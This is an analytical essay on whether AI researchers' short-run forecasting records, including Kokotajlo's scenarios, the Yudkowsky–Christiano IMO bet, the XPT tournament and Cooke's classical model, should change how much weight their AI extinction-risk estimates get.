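Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, because people who often make extreme forecasts are the most likely to get one right. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using experiments and professional forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they looked at three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

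*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that if people check forecasts only after extreme events, forecasters aren't penalized for false alarms. Forecasters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate.

Choosing only the failures is no better. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet. All but one had expected progress too soon, but selecting for missed deadlines makes that result almost inevitable. Someone who said in 2016 that AI would need until 2050 to do something it did in 2025 was badly wrong, but never missed a deadline.

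### Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo has one of the most detailed records of anyone who expects fast and dangerous AI progress. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story about AI covering 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* grades the first three years.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
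|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which don't match the yearly figures.)

Kokotajlo's hit rate is 54% if only the forecasts marked "right" count, 67% if the ambiguous ones get half credit, and 73% if the grader leaves them out. A grader therefore has to keep the ambiguous forecasts and report them.

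The grading was also not blind. One person did it in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several marks after talking to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario. Readers disputed some of the marks. For example, the grader counted a forecast that hype would fade in 2024 as one of the worst misses, but a commenter thought it was exactly right.

Even so, the record is impressive. Kokotajlo expected training runs costing over $100 million, revenue high enough to pay for them, and models that write notes to themselves before answering. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. He admits he "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which he had expected to help split the internet into separate political camps. He overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories,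 though he says his forecasts were too vague to show by how much. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and now puts the number in the billions.

In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes capable of seizing control from humans. They graded its first year themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that real progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

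The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They prefer to average by category because seven of the 15 concern computing power. Because the graph they originally published contained an error, progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete can be scored as either slightly faster than predicted (1.04 times the pace) or much slower (0.66 times). They disclosed all of this, but a grader with rules fixed in advance wouldn't have had to make these choices.

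The survey of 421 people that Epoch AI reviewed provides a baseline for judging *AI 2027*'s forecasts. Both the respondents and *AI 2027* were too optimistic about SWE-bench, but *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was much closer to the actual figure than the typical respondent's.

In response, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030 by early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

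### Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic and a bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he considered that outcome nearly certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's record gives no reason to trust his estimate more than those of other researchers.

In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 at the latest and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself and transform the world. Garfinkel says Yudkowsky underrated the computing power and data that progress has since required.

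Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and later explained that they were the ones that came to mind first. He wrote that he should have said so in the original essay, and that he might drop one of the weaker examples. The list therefore shows that Yudkowsky has made serious, confident mistakes about technology, but not how often he makes them. Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's account of that period is mainly about why he took so long to worry about AI, not about the dates he predicted wrongly.

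One researcher replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers, since people with cleaner records have mostly made no big claims. He would correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence but still give his general view a lot of weight. Another commenter answered that the numbers matter too, because preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 99.99% chance of doom from AI would make that work 10,000 times less valuable, while a 50% chance would only halve its value. On calibration, Garfinkel seems right that being the first to take a danger seriously doesn't make someone good at estimating its probability.

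Yudkowsky also has at least one clear success. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky

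log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit,

which means that someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, enough to raise his relative weight by only a tenth.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, and the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Christiano had already published detailed rules for settling the bet, on the page for the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky appears to have won under those rules.

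A factor of two is modest, and both men had thought gold unlikely. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. The bet was also about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not whether it will kill people.

### Hinton, LeCun and Marcus

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of the best-known people warning about AI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI. None of the three has published a scenario as detailed as Kokotajlo's, but some of their statements are specific enough to grade.

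| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading images |
| LeCun, 2016 | Machines will learn mostly from data that people haven't labelled | None | Right for language models |
| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | None ("never") | Wrong |
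| LeCun, 2025 | Nobody sensible will build AI systems around today's kind of language model | 2030 | Open |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI will fail at least three of five tests, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | End of 2029 | Open |
| Marcus, 2024 | No GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust cure for made-up answers | End of 2024 | Right |

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He also said that people should stop training radiologists. A grader should record the forecast and the advice separately, because software could read scans better than people while hospitals still needed radiologists for other work. In 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had been wrong about the timing but not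 the direction. He also said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is a fair concession but narrows the original claim.

LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn about the table. About a year later, GPT-4 answered such questions easily. A defender could reply that by then people had discussed his example online, so the answer was in the training data. LeCun's claim would have been much easier to test if he had specified a set of unpublished questions of the same kind.

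Marcus's list for 2024 also included "no massive advance". OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, that year, and two graders could easily disagree about whether those count as a massive advance. His 2022 forecast was an offer to bet Elon Musk $100,000 at even odds, which Musk never accepted. The offer shows only that Marcus thought he was more likely than not to win. He could have given Musk's side a 2% chance or a 45% chance. Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on whether AI can do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

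### Hit rates and calibration curves

A calibration curve compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened, and most public records lack the probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. That rate would be poor if its writers had been 90% sure of each forecast and very good if they had been 20% sure. People also choose what to predict in public, often favoring surprising claims, so they might be much more accurate on questions somebody else chose.

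Even without a calibration curve, a record can show how specific a researcher is willing to be. A grader can calculate the share of their statements that name an event, a threshold and a date. Specific researchers are easier to prove wrong, so they will probably have more known mistakes than someone who is vaguer and no more accurate.

The direction of someone's errors is also informative if the grader has collected all their forecasts, not only the famous ones. Kokotajlo expected propaganda and chip factories too soon but underestimated how many people would use chatbots, so he erred in both directions. LeCun underestimated AI when he made his mistake about the table. If a complete record showed that someone expected harms too early but judged capabilities well, readers would have a reason to discount that person's warnings in particular.

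The most useful part of a researcher's public record can be how they respond to being wrong. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano explained that he had first thought gold was out of reach because people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He said on Manifold that he had raised his estimate after looking at actual problems, and that progress in mathematics had since been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, recalled that in 2021 he predicted AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about fast progress, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them publicly since 2019. In a discussion of his *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, some readers accused him of interpreting his own wording too generously,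 which is a good reason to have outsiders do the grading.

Researchers can make a calibration curve possible by stating probabilities from the start. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists ten tasks and gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten such forecasts a year for a decade would put 50 forecasts at each of two points on the curve, neither of them near 1%.

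## Whether short-run accuracy says anything about long-run risk estimates

A researcher who publishes dated probabilities every year will eventually have a calibration curve, but only for questions that resolve within a few years. The curve is evidence about the reliability of her estimate for 2100 only if people who are good at short-run questions are also good at long-run ones. The best evidence on whether they are comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), because the same people answered both kinds.

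### The tournament's 38 questions

The questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Raw scores on these questions can't simply be averaged, because an error about the price of hydrogen is in dollars and an error on a yes-or-no question is a squared probability. Participants also answered different selections of questions, some harder than others.

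The usual solution is to standardise. For each question, the scorer subtracts the average penalty from a person's penalty and divides by the standard deviation. If the average penalty is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, someone with a penalty of 0.10 did two standard deviations better than average. The scorer can then average these standardised scores across questions. They measure only how people did relative to each other, so they can be the same whether the whole group was accurate or badly wrong.

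The Forecasting Research Institute reports the tournament's results in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants and least accurate group | 0.18 apart, not statistically significant |
| Median participant and educated members of the public | Participants better by 1.82 |
| Median of participants' forecasts and individual forecasts | Median better by about 1 |
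| Individual forecasts and a "no change" rule | Individuals did not do better |
| Individual forecasts and a rule that extends the current trend | Individuals did not do better |

A gap of 1.82 separates the 50th percentile from the 3rd, while a gap of 0.18 separates the 50th from only about the 57th. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The median forecasts may have been slightly more accurate than the "no change" rule, but they were not more accurate than the trend line.

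The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly, such as carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On unlikely events, a rule that always predicts no change scores slightly better than a careful forecaster each time nothing happens. The same rule would put the risk of extinction from AI at zero, and it would score well for as long as extinction didn't happen.

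The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the worried participants nor the sceptics can cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters agree with them.

### How much the missing correlation proves

With only 38 resolved questions, the tournament measured each person's skill imprecisely, which makes real correlations look weaker. The expected observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. If the reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.27, and one of 0.25 would appear as 0.14. In a group of 169 people with no true correlation, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.15 or below -0.15 about one time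 in twenty. The tournament could therefore have detected a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The participants were also unusually similar in skill, since nearly all of them were much better than the public. Suppose accuracy and risk estimates have a correlation of 0.4 in the wider population, and participants vary half as much in skill as that population does. The correlation among participants would then be about 0.21, and the imprecise measurement would reduce it to 0.12. (A study of basketball players would have the same trouble showing that height matters.)

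Opposite effects on different topics may also have cancelled out. Forecasts of rapid progress scored well on AI but badly on renewable energy and carbon capture, and on unlikely events the lowest probabilities scored best. If worried participants did better than others on AI and worse on unlikely events, their overall accuracy would look average. Separate correlations for each topic could reveal this, although there are few AI questions and they may all reflect the same surprise about language models.

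Karger and colleagues observed that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, so their short-run scores would probably not differ much from the sceptics'.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about digital minds (computers with experiences of their own), found a similar result. It compared participants' views with how well they predicted each other's answers. Better predictors tended to expect faster growth once digital minds exist, but no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The survey measured skill with only two questions, so its measure was even less precise than the tournament's.

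### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and volcanologists have long needed probabilities for things they can't observe in time. Many use the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. Its applications include nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

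Each expert answers the questions of real interest and usually about ten test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the four bins in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

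The calibration score is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. To calculate it, let *s* be the share of the N true values that fell into a bin and *p* the share that should have. The organiser adds up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins, multiplies the sum by 2N and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows three possible results for ten questions.

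| Below the low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the low and high values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weight far more than information does because it varies so much. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's in the same study.

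Most experts score badly on calibration. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 studies and found that 75% scored below 0.05. Cooke reports in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so the experts' reputations wouldn't have helped anyone find the other 25%.

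### Does the weighting work?

There is fairly good evidence that short-run accuracy predicts accuracy on other questions, at least when they are similar to the test questions. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's test questions and checked the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance-weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 42 of 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would happen about once in five million attempts. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, the performance-weighted forecasts did slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54.

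They also tested whether luck explained the differences between experts by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. Performance varied much more within the real panels than within the shuffled ones, so some experts really were better than others on those questions.

Typical errors shrank as well. When Cooke and colleagues took the median of the weighted forecasts, it was closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' best guesses, whose errors were 1.65 times as large. (Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but it is a reduction of about 39%.)

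Early validation studies tested the weighted forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, and used a measure that may have favoured the method. Later studies fixed the first problem by using some questions to set the weights and others to test the forecasts, but their results were mixed at first. Colson and Cooke describe one team that found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies, then no significant difference when it extended the analysis to 40. They partly blame the team's practice of removing one question at a time, which they consider biased against weighting.

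The small number of test questions is harder to defend. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Ten questions can show that an expert's ranges are far too narrow, but they can't rank two reasonably good experts. Using a p-value as a weight makes this worse, because a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. There is about a one-in-nine chance that one of two such experts will score at least nine times as high as the other.

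Test questions can also depend on each other. In one of the studies Calleo examined, many of the 21 questions were about terrorist attacks and conflicts in different regions, so a worldwide surge in violence would have made every expert look wrong on many questions at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. After correcting for this, all 15 experts who answered every question still looked poorly calibrated, though by a smaller margin. In another study, the correction raised one expert's score from 0.015, a clear rejection, to 0.079, which is acceptable, but only under some assumptions about how the questions were related.

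### Test questions for AI risk

An early experiment by Cooke and colleagues suggests that test questions must come from the field being judged. They compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, but the two groups performed similarly on general knowledge. Someone's forecasts of hydrogen prices may therefore be a poor guide to their judgment about AI.

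Choosing the questions is easiest when the past contains many examples of the thing to be predicted. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices and used the results to weight their forecasts of future changes. AI catastrophes have no past values, so an organiser would have to use smaller events that might involve some of the same causes. Experts could give low, median and high values for quantities such as:

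- the share of runs in which a model cheats on a set of tests whose results are still unpublished
- the number of novices who will complete a laboratory task in a trial that is under way
- the number of data breaches a regulator will record next quarter

If a researcher's ranges contained almost none of the true values, that would be some reason to trust her less about larger dangers. Good ranges would be weaker evidence that she is right about those dangers, because the classical model tests whether about 5% of outcomes fall above a high value, while the dispute about AI is over outcomes that may have a 0.1% chance. An organiser who asked for values with only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded would need 1,000 questions to expect one true value above them.

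The model's validation has a similar gap. Organisers rarely get to observe the quantities they want to estimate, so nearly all the evidence shows that experts' skill on some test questions carries over to others they answered in the same study, not that it lasts for decades.

### Forecasts over decades

In a 2019 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on this question in forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found little he could learn from. Most of the forecasts were too vague to grade, few included probabilities, and hardly anyone had compared them with a simple baseline. Without a baseline, a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy.

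In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

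That is some support for using short-run records, provided they cover the same subject. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI changes quickly. They also checked how the results would differ if history had gone another way. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So even after 25 years, a single event could have changed who looked like the better forecaster.

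Forecasting platforms have far more data, but it is difficult to interpret. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that few users updated their predictions, and that updating wasn't associated with better Brier scores overall. Scores at different horizons also depend on how hard the questions are. One way to allow for this is to calculate the score a forecaster should expect if her probabilities are right. Someone who always says 80% should expect

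0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If a researcher is equally confident on one-year and five-year questions, but her Brier score is 0.16 on the first and 0.25 on the second, she has become overconfident at the longer range.

Forecasting platforms also have a selection problem. Metaculus opened in 2015, so a question there about whether an event will happen by 2045 can have resolved by now only if the event has already happened or become impossible. Resolved long-range questions therefore include too many events that happened early, which makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are.

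The XPT will provide a cleaner test in 2030, when its participants' eight-year forecasts can be scored. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, though neither answer would show whether such a system is dangerous. Superforecasters gave a "yes" a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

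### What a good record should change

Benchmark results can't settle a dispute between two researchers who agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether anyone can control it. The results can still affect an onlooker's opinion of the dispute by changing how fast she expects progress to be. Suppose she gives fast and slow progress a 50% chance each, and thinks the more worried researcher has a 60% chance of being right about safety if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Benchmark results then come in that are 10 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. Her confidence in fast progress rises to 91%, and her confidence in the worried view rises from 40% to 56%. More results of this kind could never raise it above 60%, because that is the chance she gives the worried view if progress is fast.

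Now take the two researchers from the first section, who put the risk of extinction at 10% and 0.1%. An onlooker who trusts them equally should put it at

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%.

Suppose the worried researcher's short-run record is better, and favours her by 3 to 1. If skill at short-run questions certainly carries over to extinction risk, the onlooker should now give her a weight of 75%, which makes the estimate 7.5%. But if there is only a 30% chance that skill carries over, the estimate is

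0.3 × 7.525% + 0.7 × 5.05% ≈ 5.8%.

(An onlooker could instead average the odds, 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 to 1, and get 6.2%. That is right only if the record is also evidence that skill carries over, which would have to be shown separately.)

| What the short-run record favours | Estimate if skill certainly carries over | Estimate with a 30% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.05% | 5.05% |
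| The worried researcher, 3 to 1 | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| The sceptic, 3 to 1 | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| The worried researcher, overwhelmingly | 10% | 6.5% |
| The sceptic, overwhelmingly | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The 30% is invented, and we can't get the right figure from the tournament or the longer-range studies. With a chance that low, the estimate stays between 3.6% and 6.5% whatever the short-run record is, and it depends much more on the onlooker's starting weights.

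The way she combines the two numbers also matters. If she takes the geometric mean of the odds, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it looks for questions that divide people, equal weights give about 1% instead of 5.05%. The ordinary average makes sense if she thinks one of the two researchers must be right, while the geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both are off and the truth probably lies between them. Ordinary averages can also be unstable when opinions vary this widely. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors seem to include some enormous ones, and showed with simulated data that averages of such numbers may never stabilize as more experts are added.

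### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that estimating a risk requires either a set of similar past events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. Forecasters have neither for AI extinction, so they must rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can tell from forecasters' track records whose judgment to trust, because overstating a tiny risk barely worsens a forecaster's score, which is true of the Brier score. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

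The weighting example supports their position more than they might expect. If a third researcher says 60% and the onlooker trusts all three equally, her estimate rises from 5% to 23%. A government that averaged opinions this way would give the most influence to whoever named the highest number, and would have no practical way to check that number.

Ezra Karger and other forecasting researchers reply that imperfect numbers are better than the unstated ones officials would otherwise act on. With explicit numbers, people can at least see which decisions depend on the disagreement. The researchers at 10% and 0.1% should both support a precaution that is justified whenever the risk exceeds 0.05%, and both oppose one that is justified only above 20%. They need to settle their disagreement only for precautions whose thresholds fall between their estimates. This seems a better use for the numbers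 than averaging them, and it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts of advanced AI as scenarios to prepare for, in the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend deciding in advance which developments should make a government reconsider, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. They also note that an official can't learn from a bare 20% forecast whether a particular policy would lower that probability. But planners still need some sense of probability, because they can't prepare for every scenario somebody finds plausible.

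Others would judge the arguments directly instead of relying on risk estimates or forecasting records. A record is indirect evidence about someone's reasoning, and anyone who can examine the reasoning itself may not need it. An argument about why AI systems would resist being shut down is right or wrong whether or not the person making it predicted the price of hydrogen. But in the tournament, neither side's arguments changed the other's views much. Clever people disagreed about whether the same arguments were convincing, so at least some of them must have judged those arguments badly.

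A short-run record is still useful for finding people whose probabilities deserve little trust on any subject. The gap between the tournament's participants and the public was about ten times the gap between its best and worst groups, so even a few dozen questions can distinguish careless forecasters from competent ones. When competent forecasters' risk estimates differ, choosing between 10% and 0.1% will have to depend mostly on arguments and on tests of their implications for existing AI systems.
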